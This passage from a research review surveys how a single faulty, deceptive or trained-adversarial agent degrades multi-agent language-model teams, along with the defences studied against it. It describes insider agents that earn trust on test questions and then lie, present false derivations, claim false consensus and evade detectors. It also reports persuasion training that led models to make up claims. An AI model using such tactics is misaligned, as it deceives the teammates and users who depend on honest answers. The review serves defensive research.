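In the model, honest agents can protect themselves by becoming less susceptible or by trusting the deviant less. But less susceptible agents are also slower to accept good arguments, so Abedini and colleagues built a defence that changes the trust weights instead.

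The owner of the system first has all the agents answer ten warm-up questions with known answers. Each agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy before discussion, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The system then prints this weight beside each of the agent's messages and instructs the others to follow the most trusted agents over a simple majority. In a second version, every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random 20% of the questions during the actual work.

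Against a deviant that always lied, the warm-up lowered attack success in all five models tested, for example from 0.22 to 0.03 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.19 to 0.02 for GPT-5 mini. The version with random updates worked almost as well for these two models, but it raised attack success from 0.10 to 0.16 for MiniMax-M2.5.

The researchers then had the deviant answer the warm-up questions correctly and start lying afterwards. Because the weights no longer changed, the deviant kept the trust it had earned, and the defence made the groups much easier to mislead. With GPT-OSS-120B, attack success was 0.09 without the defence and 0.95 with it. The defended groups of GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B agents had rates of 0.83 and 0.61. Ahn and Chang's attacker exploited a shared memory in a similar way, by first helping the team succeed.

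Combining the warm-up with random updates undid much of the damage. Attack success fell to 0.08 for Qwen3-235B, 0.35 for GPT-5 mini and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, although the last two rates were still higher than with no defence. The attack was a worst case because the deviant knew exactly when the warm-up ended.

The main practical limit is that the defence needs questions with known answers, both at the start and during the work. A team that plans a project or writes a report produces few results that anyone can immediately mark as right or wrong. The owner could mix in test questions, but a deviant that recognizes them can answer only those honestly. Trust scores also measure competence, so the defence may silence an honest agent that does badly on the test questions but is right about the task.

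### A majority or one confident voice

The trust weights combine an agent's tendency to follow the majority with its tendency to follow whoever sounds most certain. If agents mainly follow the majority, honest teammates protect each other from a single deviant as long as they can hear each other, but one deviant may be enough to mislead the group if agents mainly follow the most certain speaker.

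In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared these influences in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone and then again after reading scripted messages from other agents. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA has difficult science questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions without answer options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models changed to the other agents' wrong answer.

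| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong peers, expressing certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers, giving a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

A single peer had about half to two thirds as much effect as four. Peers were less persuasive on all three sets of questions when they expressed certainty, and they were slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason. These two tests used groups of four, so they don't directly show how one very confident agent would fare against honest teammates.

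A single correct peer made a large difference, even when the majority was wrong. This fits the results for the star network, where a deviant agent at the hub keeps the leaves from getting each other's messages. The correct answer seems to matter more than the disagreement itself. When Hussain and Nielbo replaced the correct peer with one that proposed a second wrong answer, the new peer gave the models little protection.

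In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that agreement among peers influenced language models far more than a peer's rank did. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters read answers from six peers, one of which sometimes had a title such as "research director". When three of the six peers were right, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers, or 20.6% if one peer had a title. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, even when no peer had a title.

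*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) similarly found that eight models conformed to a social norm about as often when a few people had mentioned it casually as when it came from top management.

Whether an agent changes its answer to match a peer's depends more on how plausible the peer's answer already seems to it than on who the peer is. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) showed an agent one peer's answer, chosen from the agent's own ranking of the options. The agent switched 48% of the time when the peer gave its second-ranked option and 29% when the peer gave its last-ranked option. Describing the peer as an employer instead of an employee raised switching only from 52% to 54%. Agents that were unsure of their own answers switched most.

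*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same preference for nearby answers in frontier models and finds that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. A deviant agent might therefore persuade its teammates more effectively through a series of small, plausible steps than by insisting on an answer they find absurd.

In Hu and Qu's experiment, models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers after reading unattributed lines that stated a wrong answer, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check again. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. Much of what looks like social pressure is thus a response to the text itself. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so stronger ones may behave differently.

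If an honest agent accepts a deviant's claim and repeats it, the others see two agents agreeing, although the claim still has only one source. In the petFood case, the deviant convinced the hub first, and the leaves then heard the claim from the hub, an honest teammate.

Other results suggest that agents respond less evenly to the number of peers who disagree with them than the Friedkin-Johnsen model assumes. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed with them on a yes-or-no question. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept its answer until more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer when only a minority did. Such thresholds are consistent with the model, since an answer flips when a gradually changing belief passes the halfway point. But in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), conformity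 jumped when a majority grew from five of six peers to all six. With fixed trust weights, the sixth peer should add no more pressure than the fifth. Unanimity seems to have an effect of its own, which would help groups with several honest members who can all be heard.

Making agents more stubborn can also make them less likely to accept correct answers from their peers, which conformity rates alone don't show. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often models accepted such corrections after making a mistake. Asking a model to reflect before answering helped it keep 7.9 percentage points more of its correct answers on MMLU, but it accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. All five methods that asked for an immediate answer showed the same kind of trade-off. Asking the model to work through the question first avoided the trade-off, but only in subjects such as mathematics, where models could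 often derive the answer themselves and so check a peer's claim instead of deciding how much to trust it. In those subjects, it raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of right ones by 9.6.

### Changed beliefs and broken conventions

In a co-trained team, a deviant can mislead its teammates by breaking a convention, such as the meaning of the light in Cat and Dog, because their response to the signal is fixed. A language-model agent weighs a false claim against what it already believes, so the claim's effect depends on how plausible it is and who else is speaking. This gives honest teammates a chance to object before the group acts, which they don't have when responses are fixed.

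When a partner returns to the usual convention, its signals work again at once, though the team may still be in a bad position. A false belief, however, can remain after the deviant has gone. In the earlier example of the connected group, agents with an attachment of one third would gradually return to their initial belief if the deviant left, because they still give that belief some weight. Agents without attachment would keep whatever opinion they had reached by then, because the group would have no disagreement left to make them reconsider.

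## What one faulty or hostile member costs a language-model team

In experiments with groups of language-model agents, the harm done by one faulty or hostile member ranges from almost none to failure of the whole task. Even if that member misleads a few teammates, the team's result may not change, because the others may outvote it or notice the mistake in time. How much harm it does depends largely on whether the group averages its members' opinions, whether anyone checks the faulty member's work, its position in the group, and whether it can damage something all the members share.

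### Averaging weakens a saboteur

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of language models rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire at sea. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds. In some teams, one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, while the others had only their general knowledge. At every team size tested, teams with a saboteur did only slightly worse than teams without one.

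The researchers suspect that the agents' habit of compromising protected them. In other runs, one member had expert information about every item. Working alone on the moon task, the expert misplaced the items by a total of 14.8 positions on average. A team of four was off by 25.4, even though it included the expert, knew who it was and had been told to start from its ranking. Four experts together were off by only 16.2, so discussion itself did little harm. The more often the other members proposed a middle ground, the further the team fell behind its expert, and larger teams fell further behind than smaller ones.

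Simple arithmetic shows why averaging works well against a saboteur in a ranking task. Suppose three honest agents all put an item in position $r$ and the saboteur reverses their list, putting the item in position $16 - r$. The average position is

$$\frac{3r + (16 - r)}{4} = \frac{r}{2} + 4.$$

The average positions are closer together than the honest ones, but they still rise with $r$, so sorting by average position restores the honest ranking. Real agents disagree, so a saboteur can swap items that the others placed close together, but it cannot reverse the list. An expert's ranking also counts for only a quarter of the average, however good it is.

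The evidence for this protection is weak. Pappu and colleagues ran each condition of the sabotage test only three times, with two small, older models, and did not test whether compromise caused the robustness. The saboteur's ranking may also have been so bad that the agents dismissed it.

Averaging also protected a group in *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took five fine-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a sixth, malicious one. In one arrangement, the system wrote each answer by averaging the scores that all six models gave to each possible next piece of text. Over ten sets of questions, the malicious model did not lower the group's average performance. But this method usually requires models that divide text into the same units, so it doesn't suit every mixed group.

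Many decisions, such as a choice between two diagnoses, cannot be settled by averaging, and one persuasive agent may win the others over completely. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found that a single adversary arguing coherently and confidently could lower a debating group's accuracy by 10–40% and increase agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help. The attack became stronger when the system generated several versions of an argument and kept the best, or looked up documents to support it. Even poorly chosen documents made a flawed argument more credible.

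Debate can also lower accuracy when every member is honest. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found this even in groups where the stronger models were in the majority. The harm a hostile debater does is therefore the drop in accuracy relative to an honest debate, not relative to a perfect score.

### Whether anyone checks the work

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests six existing systems with one faulty agent in each. The systems had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make hidden mistakes, or replaced a fifth of the lines in its messages with wrong ones. The other agents did not know about the fault. On scales from 0 to 100, the teams lost an average of 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic with trick questions, 5.4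 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation.

This order may seem surprising, because a program is easier to check than a translation. The scoring partly explains it, since one wrong line can make a whole program fail, while one poor phrase barely changes a translation's score. The agents also failed to look for mistakes they could have found. The table shows this for a programming team with an analyst, a tester and a faulty coder.

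| Repair | No fault | Faulty instructions | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The Challenger is text added to every agent's instructions that lets agents question the messages they receive. It adds no new agent or information, yet it recovered 83% of the lost points in one case and 88% in the other. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them before they arrive. Using both recovered 96.4% of the loss caused by the faulty instructions.

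Checking with a tool helps only against errors the tool can detect. This team had a compiler, so invalid code did it little harm. A program that runs but does the wrong thing, for example because a loop starts at 1 instead of 0, is harder to catch. Three of the six systems did better when the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In one case, an agent that corrected an inserted error also fixed an existing mistake. Such double checking helps explain why some systems scored higher with inserted errors than without them.

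The agents were also too willing to believe comments. In one example, an agent found a bug and asked for a correction. The faulty agent returned the same code but claimed in a comment that it had fixed the bug, and the first agent approved it. Such comments could mislead all six systems.

A more capable model did not make the teams much safer. Inserted errors lowered scores by 12.1 points for GPT-3.5 teams and 11.3 for GPT-4o teams. Rewriting an agent's instructions to make it introduce hidden mistakes lowered scores by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 but 18.2 with GPT-4o, because the stronger model followed those instructions better. Both models are now old, but a newer model may likewise improve the faulty agent as much as the agents that have to catch it.

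Language models seem to be more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents, and more reliable as a result, according to *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025). But when *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tested whether a team leader would reject wrong answers from a misleading advisor, the outcome depended heavily on the wording of the leader's prompt, the task, the number and order of agents, and even the agents' names. The loss measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's loss with another.

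### Where the deviant sits

Huang and colleagues also compared three ways of arranging a team. A faulty agent lowered performance by 23.7 points in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. The loss was 10.5 points in flat systems, where all agents talk to each other, and 5.5 in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent directs or judges the others. The researchers attribute the smaller loss in hierarchical systems to the top agent, which sees several answers to the same problem and can reject the bad one.

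The exact figures are uncertain. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones were also tested only on programming, where faults do the most harm. More importantly, the top agent in the hierarchical systems was never the faulty one. When the researchers gave faulty instructions to agents that directed others, the teams did worse. A software team solved 22.0% of the programming tasks with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer.

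Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found nearly the opposite order. They disrupted messages instead of agents, so messages arrived late, damaged, incomplete or not at all. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, but linear and hierarchical teams completed only 3.3% and 3.2%. Most of the difference arose when an agent passed its evidence to the agent that would verify it or make the decision. If that message failed to arrive, flat teams succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the others. When they disrupted earlier messages, the three arrangements differed by less than 0.7 points.

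Across the two studies, a team's resilience seems to depend more on having a second route to the information than on being flat or hierarchical. Flat teams did well in Zhou and colleagues' tests because the final agent could still get the evidence another way, and the top agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems had other answers to compare. It also matters whether the receiver knows that something is missing. Of the failures caused by incomplete messages, 76.2% came with no immediate warning.

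When a router sends each question to just one of a team's models, no other model can correct a bad answer. Yang and colleagues' malicious model did the most damage in this arrangement. In the worst cases, it lowered average performance by 21.7% with one router and 35.0% with another, compared with 4.8% in a debate and 7.1% when models gave each other feedback. Losses varied widely around the averages for all arrangements and kinds of malicious model, which were 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety.

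The damage also depended on how the researchers made the model malicious. A model that was only prompted to behave badly lowered performance by about 3% with routers. One trained by reinforcement learning to give bad answers lowered it by 12.3%, and one whose internal activations the researchers shifted towards malice did even more harm. None of these models had been optimized against the particular team, so the results don't show how much damage a model optimized that way could do.

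To repair the teams, Yang and colleagues had an outside supervisor score every model's first answer and exclude the lowest-scoring models before the rest worked together. The supervisor was either another language model or a model trained to rate answers. They report that their repairs recovered 95.31% of performance on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' 96.4%, because it compares the repaired team's score with the original team's rather than the points regained with the points lost. In one safety test, a malicious model lowered the score from 0.568 to 0.368, and a supervisor raised it to 0.541. The repaired team reached 95% of the original score but regained only 87% of the lost points.

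Some of the recovery also came from excluding weak honest models. In one programming test, the original team solved 64.3% of the problems, but the team with a malicious member and a supervisor solved 87.9%. Safety remained the hardest area, with recovery averaging about 89% on the same safety test.

### Damage to something shared

A deviant agent can harm a group without persuading anyone if it can act directly on something the whole group needs. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents that shared a resource, such as a stock of fish, for up to 12 rounds. The agents talked before each round, then decided how much to take. One of them was uncooperative in one of six ways, including greed, deception, threats and panic buying. The table shows the average over these six behaviours.

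| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Catch per agent, all cooperative | Catch per agent, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

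Only the two GPT models kept the resource from running out for all 12 rounds when everyone cooperated. Mistral-7B agents used it up in the first round even without a deviant, so adding one could not make the outcome worse.

Under one plan, the greedy agent took 25 units in each of the first five rounds and openly announced that it would take all it could. Cooperative GPT agents took 10 units each per round, or 40 in total. The other three could have kept to that total by taking only 5 each, but this would have rewarded the greedy agent. The harm came from how much the agent took, so disbelieving what it said would not have saved the fish. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tried using language models to detect uncooperative agents, but the models largely missed some behaviours. Even a detected agent does harm until the others can exclude it or limit how much it takes.

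If the deviant member only stops working, its teammates can sometimes make up for it. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026), simulated robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato into a fridge within 30 steps. The researchers added a false notice to one robot's observations, telling it that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that it should break them. In a team of two, the other robot carried out 35% more actions towards the real task than usual, but the team finished in none of five runs, compared with two out of five without the attack. In a team of three, the two unaffected robots also did more work, and the team finished in four out of five runs, again compared with two out of five without the attack.

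There were too few runs to conclude that the attack helped the larger team. GPT-4o mini chose the next action for all the robots in a single call, so they were not fully independent agents. The extra effort probably came from this planner redistributing work, rather than from teammates noticing a problem on their own.

The shared call also spread the attack. When the false notice was only in the first robot's observations, the second robot still broke things in all five runs. In a later test of the same attack, it did so in three of five runs with the shared call and in none when each robot had its own call.

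More effort could not undo the damage once a robot had destroyed an object. In another task, a single robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl into the fridge. The attack made it break the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before it had put the mug away. Even if the robot then returned to its task, it could deliver only two of the three items. Teammates can correct a false belief or take over unfinished work, but protecting an irreplaceable object requires stopping the harmful action beforehand.

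### How much of the loss is further damage?

Three of these experiments allow a rough division of the loss into lost contribution and further damage.

| Experiment | All honest | Without the deviant's work | With the deviant | Lost contribution | Further damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: school mathematics with a router, % correct | 73.8 | 73.8 | 26.0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues: GPT-4.1 mini, catch per agent | 120 | 90 | 47.7 | 30 | 42.3 |
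| Nagaraja and colleagues: two robots, % of items delivered | 67 | 77 | 47 | −10 | 30 |

Yang and colleagues added their malicious model to a complete team, so none of the loss came from missing honest work. With a router, the loss came entirely from the malicious model's own answers, because the models did not discuss the questions. The row shows the most harmful kind of malicious model, and another kind lowered the score on the same questions by only one point.

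The table's figures for the fishing group are based on the assumption that, with one agent idle, the other three would have continued to catch 10 units per round. They could probably have caught more, in which case the lost contribution would be smaller and the further damage larger.

The robot figures use a single robot working alone in place of a team with an idle member. The lone robot delivered more than the honest pair, which is why the lost contribution is negative. These averages come from only five or ten runs, but they suggest that the attacked robot's partner would have done better alone.

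The same calculation does not work for Huang and colleagues' linear programming team. If the coder did nothing and no one else took over, the team would have no program and score close to zero, so a faulty coder that left the team with 43.3 points was better than an idle one. A single agent may be a more useful comparison. Across all tasks, honest teams scored about 5 points more than a single agent, but a faulty member lowered their score by more than 10. A user who cannot rule out such a fault may therefore do better with one agent than with an unprotected team.

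These losses can't be compared directly with the fall of Lin and colleagues' StarCraft win rate to 0%, because a win rate counts only complete success. The team's reward in that experiment fell by only about half. In the fishing experiment, GPT-4.1 mini groups with an uncooperative member likewise look as fragile as the StarCraft team when judged by complete success. The share that lasted all 12 rounds fell from 100% to 0%, while the average catch fell by 60%.

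A faulty or hostile member usually harms a team's accuracy on a set of questions less than its ability to reach agreement, because each question counts separately and one honest agent can often answer it alone. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of Qwen3 agents had to settle on a common number, with no agent preferring any particular one. A single disruptive member was enough to make successful agreement collapse. Even without one, groups agreed less often when their prompts mentioned that disruptive members might be present.

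The adversaries also differ. Lin and colleagues trained theirs to minimize the team's reward, whereas most of the language-model deviants followed a prompt or passed on errors that someone had inserted. The survival world ALEM would suit a fairer comparison, since Tessera and colleagues have already tested both kinds of team there, though without a deviant member.

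## Adversaries trained against the team

Comparing prompted language-model deviants with the adversaries that researchers optimized against co-trained teams confuses how fragile a team is with how hard someone tried to break it. The direction of the error is known. Let $P(a)$ be the team's performance when its deviant member follows policy $a$, and let $A$ be the set of all policies open to that member. Then

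$$\min_{a \in A} P(a) \le P(a_{\text{prompted}}).$$

A group's score against a prompted adversary is thus an upper bound on its score against the worst possible adversary. The worst-case score may be close to this bound or far below it, and only testing with a stronger attacker can show which. A trained adversary also gives only an upper bound, because training may miss the most harmful policy.

### An insider that learns how its teammates react

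Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, placed one hostile agent, which they call an insider, among three honest ones. The insider can only send messages and declare answers, as an ordinary member would. It can't alter the other agents' prompts or outputs, or access their weights. It has a description of how the group is organized, the honest agents' instructions, and records of earlier conversations, and it can take part in a limited number of live conversations.

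The insider learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the group fail. As with Lin and colleagues' StarCraft adversary, this is a single-agent problem because the other members' weights stay fixed. Training against real language-model agents is slow and expensive, so the insider learns mostly from a smaller language model that imitates the honest agents' messages and decisions, much as Li and colleagues' adversary used a learned predictor of its teammates' actions. After the first round of a debate, the imitation gave the same answer as the real agent 82.7% of the time. This was close to the best possible, since the real agent matched its own answer only 84.7% of the time when asked the same thing twice. When an honest agent changed its mind, the imitation predicted the new answer in 65.5% of cases, compared with 46% for a predictor that counted answers without reading the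 arguments, so the agents' reactions to an argument are fairly predictable, but only for a model that can read it.

### Preventing agreement

In the first of two tasks, agents start at random positions from 0 to 20 on a line and have ten rounds to gather at one position. In each round, they send a short message and move. Only the three honest agents have to end up together, so they don't need the insider's help, and nearly all the harm it does is further damage beyond the loss of that help.

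The honest agents in the main experiment ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Ju and colleagues then used the same insider, without retraining it, against groups built on six other models. The table shows how often the honest agents reached agreement, in percent.

| Honest agents' model | No insider | Random insider | Prompted insider | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 14.0 |
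| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5 | 61.3 | 43.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 53.0 | 43.2 | 26.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6 | 73.8 | 59.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 63.9 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

In the main experiment, the prompted insider did no more harm than one that chose its positions at random. An insider that followed a simple rule, always moving to the end of the line farthest from the others, did more harm than either and reduced agreement to 24.4%. Researchers who tested only the prompted insider would have missed more than half of the damage the trained one could do, and might have mistaken the effect of noise for that of a hostile strategy. With five of the other six models, however, the prompted insider did clearly more harm than the random one.

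In StarCraft, random actions by one unit caused 84% as much loss of reward as Lin and colleagues' trained adversary. In the Qwen3.5-9B groups, the random insider caused 48% as much damage as the trained insider, and in the four other groups where the trained insider was the strongest attacker, it caused between 33% and 47% as much. Training the adversary therefore added proportionally more damage in the language-model groups. One reason may be that the StarCraft team loses a fighter as soon as a unit stops fighting properly, which leaves little further damage for a trained adversary to do. The mismatch between the two literatures therefore distorts the results for language-model groups in particular.

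Ju and colleagues also tested an insider that learned only where to move, while another model worded its messages. This insider was hardly more effective than the simple rule, reducing agreement to 23.2%. Agreement fell to 14.0% only when the insider learned its messages and positions together.

An earlier experiment by the same group supports this. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an insider that chose positions and announced them in fixed wording. The honest agents ran on GPT-4o, a larger but older model, and wrote out brief reasoning before each move. They agreed in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% with a prompted insider and 83% with the trained one. Each figure comes from 500 games, 50 for each of ten mixes of personalities, and the three-point gap between the two insiders could be due to chance. The trained insider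 did more harm than the prompted one in five of the ten mixes and less in the other five.

Sun and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence that training helps an attacker, but it does show that the attacker needs little inside knowledge. The honest agents were instructed to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and a classifier identified every personality correctly after one game. An attacker that inferred the personalities this way did about as well as one that knew them from the start, with agreement at 84%.

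### More members, more rounds and other positions

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, adding honest agents to a connected group weakens the deviant's influence. Ju and colleagues did not find this effect in the consensus game. With four to eight honest agents and 20 rounds, the insider lowered agreement by 24 to 33 percentage points, and larger groups did not do consistently better. This is probably because agreement required every honest agent to be in the same place, so the insider could prevent it by keeping one of them apart. A majority vote does not require every agent to agree, but Ju and colleagues did not test larger groups in the debate task.

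Even after 50 rounds, 62–66% of the groups with an insider had not agreed, compared with 35–48% of those without one.

The insider's effect depended heavily on its position in the network. In groups of five honest agents, it lowered agreement from 38.4% to 17.7% when all agents could communicate with each other, and from 24.1% to 1.8% when it was the hub of a star. It did not lower agreement when it could reach only one other agent, but these cases are poor evidence that such positions are safe. Groups arranged in a chain agreed only 2.6% of the time even without an insider, so an insider at the end of the chain had almost nothing to disrupt. At a leaf of a star, the insider could reach only the hub agent, which had been instructed to be stubborn and so gave the others a steady point to converge on. A more suggestible hub might have passed on the insider's influence.

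### Misleading a debate

In the second task, four agents debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and then the honest agents gave their final answers. For each question, the insider defended a wrong option chosen at random. It had no vote, so it could change the outcome only by persuading the others.

The table gives the honest agents' accuracy on 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. With planning, the insider tries out eight messages on its model of the honest agents and sends the one that should persuade them most.

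| Insider | Honest agents' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| Untrained model with hostile instructions | 61.0 |
| Kraidia and colleagues' method, best of ten messages | 56.4 |
| Bozdag and colleagues' trained persuader | 42.8 |
| Trained insider | 31.9 |
| Trained insider with planning | 25.4 |

The untrained insider lowered the group's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and the full attack lowered it by 43.5, although both used the same small model, Qwen3-4B. A test with only this prompted insider would have revealed less than a fifth of the damage. Most of the difference came from training, since planning without training reduced accuracy only to 55.2%. Yang and colleagues' malicious models also did more harm after reinforcement learning than after prompting, though on a smaller scale.

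The trained insider typically presented a derivation that seemed to lead to the wrong option, expressed confidence in it and claimed that the group already agreed. In one debate, it wrote that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 12. An honest agent that had correctly answered 10 said it agreed with the calculation and switched. In another debate, the insider set up the equation $2r^2 + 3r - 2 = 0$ correctly but gave its roots as 1 and −2. All three honest agents adopted the insider's answer, although one line of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake, since substituting $r = 1$ gives 3, not 0.

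These arguments persuaded the agents even though every message was in plain language, which should have made a strange teammate easy to notice. A detector running on the same language model as the honest agents read each finished debate and tried to name the insider. It succeeded in only 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% for Bozdag and colleagues' persuader. In debates with no insider, it accused an honest agent 20.5% of the time. The insider may be hard to identify because it no longer stands out once it has persuaded the others.

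### Skill at persuasion or knowledge of the team?

A trained adversary may exploit the habits of one team, or it may have become better at persuading language models in general. The second would be more worrying, because the attacker could use the same agent against groups it was not trained against.

Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, trained their persuader to change the mind of a single listener, but it still lowered the group's accuracy by 26 points. The comparison in the table also favours Ju and colleagues' insider, because it had trained on MMLU-Pro questions. Bozdag and colleagues' persuader had trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On 50 new questions from that test, the two were about equally effective, reducing accuracy from 65.6% to 18.9% and 20.4% with the same planning method. On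 medical questions, which neither had trained on, Ju and colleagues' insider reduced accuracy more, from 84.0% to 33.7%, compared with 44.9% for Bozdag and colleagues' persuader.

Ju and colleagues' insider also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four sets of questions it had not trained on. The insider kept about nine tenths of its effect when the researchers reworded the honest agents' instructions. It seems to have learned mainly how to persuade, although the failures with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B show that this skill works less well on some models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a trained persuader did much better than prompted models and remained effective with listeners that were not part of its training.

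A developer could also produce a deceptive team member unintentionally by training an agent to be convincing. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for shifting a listener's belief. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, the models went from making up about one claim per game to more than six over 100 training steps. Models trained with a stubborn listener also relied on false information more often than those trained with a neutral one.

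### How far the results reach

The honest agents in these experiments were easier to mislead than many real ones would be. In the debates, one of the three was told to be extremely suggestible. That alone cannot explain the result, because the three agents averaged 25.4% accuracy, and even if the suggestible one was always wrong, the other two could have averaged at most 38.1%. But those two were told to balance their own reasoning against the others' arguments. All three could write only one to three sentences before answering, and none could run code, which would have kept them from accepting 12 as the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

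Every honest agent in Ju and colleagues' experiments also ran on a small open model, with at most 32 billion parameters in the consensus game and 9 billion in the debates. Results for stronger models are mixed. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured persuasion between recent models. Gemini 3.1 had large estimated effects on Gemma 4-31B (0.67) and GPT-5.4 Mini (0.54), but none of five persuaders, including Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6, had a positive effect on Sonnet 4.6. The persuader also mattered, since Sonnet 4.6 had almost no effect on Gemma 4-31B. A strong model may therefore resist attacks that easily mislead a weaker one, but these tests used one agent to persuade another and did not include an insider trained against a group of strong models.

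Reinforcement learning did not make the insider more effective against groups of Gemma-3-12B agents. Agreement in these groups fell from 94.1% to 75.1% with the insider as it was before reinforcement learning, and to 75.3% with the insider after it. However, the insider had practised on an imitation of Qwen3.5-9B, so this result is only an upper bound on Gemma's robustness. An insider that practised on an imitation of Gemma might do better. A larger insider might also do better, since the one in the debates had less than half as many parameters as the agents it misled.

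### A closer parallel

The earlier results on prompted saboteurs still help estimate how much harm a careless or crudely hostile member does, and the tests with inserted errors help estimate the effect of faults. Neither can show that a group would withstand an attacker that learns from the group's reactions. Pappu and colleagues' teams, for example, did only slightly worse with a saboteur that pushed the worst possible ranking, but a trained saboteur might have found that small, plausible changes to the ranking do more harm.

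Ju and colleagues' results also suggest that the two kinds of team have more in common than the earlier sections implied. Those sections contrasted language-model agents, which can update their beliefs during a conversation, with co-trained agents, whose policies are frozen. But the way language-model agents respond to a given conversation is fixed as long as their weights are, and an adversary can learn to predict it even if the agents never trained together. Joint training explains why a team depends on particular partners, but an optimized adversary can exploit any group whose responses are fixed and predictable.

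The consensus game closely resembles the task Li and colleagues gave their robots, which also had to gather in one place despite one adversary. Researchers could run both kinds of team on that task, testing each with an idle, a prompted and a trained deviant. This would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the teams and how much from their attackers.

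## Which defences carry over between the two kinds of team

Most defences block a particular cause of failure, so they can help test whether two kinds of team fail for the same reason. If training against hostile partners makes both kinds more robust, both probably failed partly because they had never learned to deal with such partners. If a filter protects one kind but does little for the other, the deviant agent probably harms the two in different ways. The test is imperfect because a defence may also fail if researchers adapt it badly or try it against a stronger attacker.

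### Training against deviants

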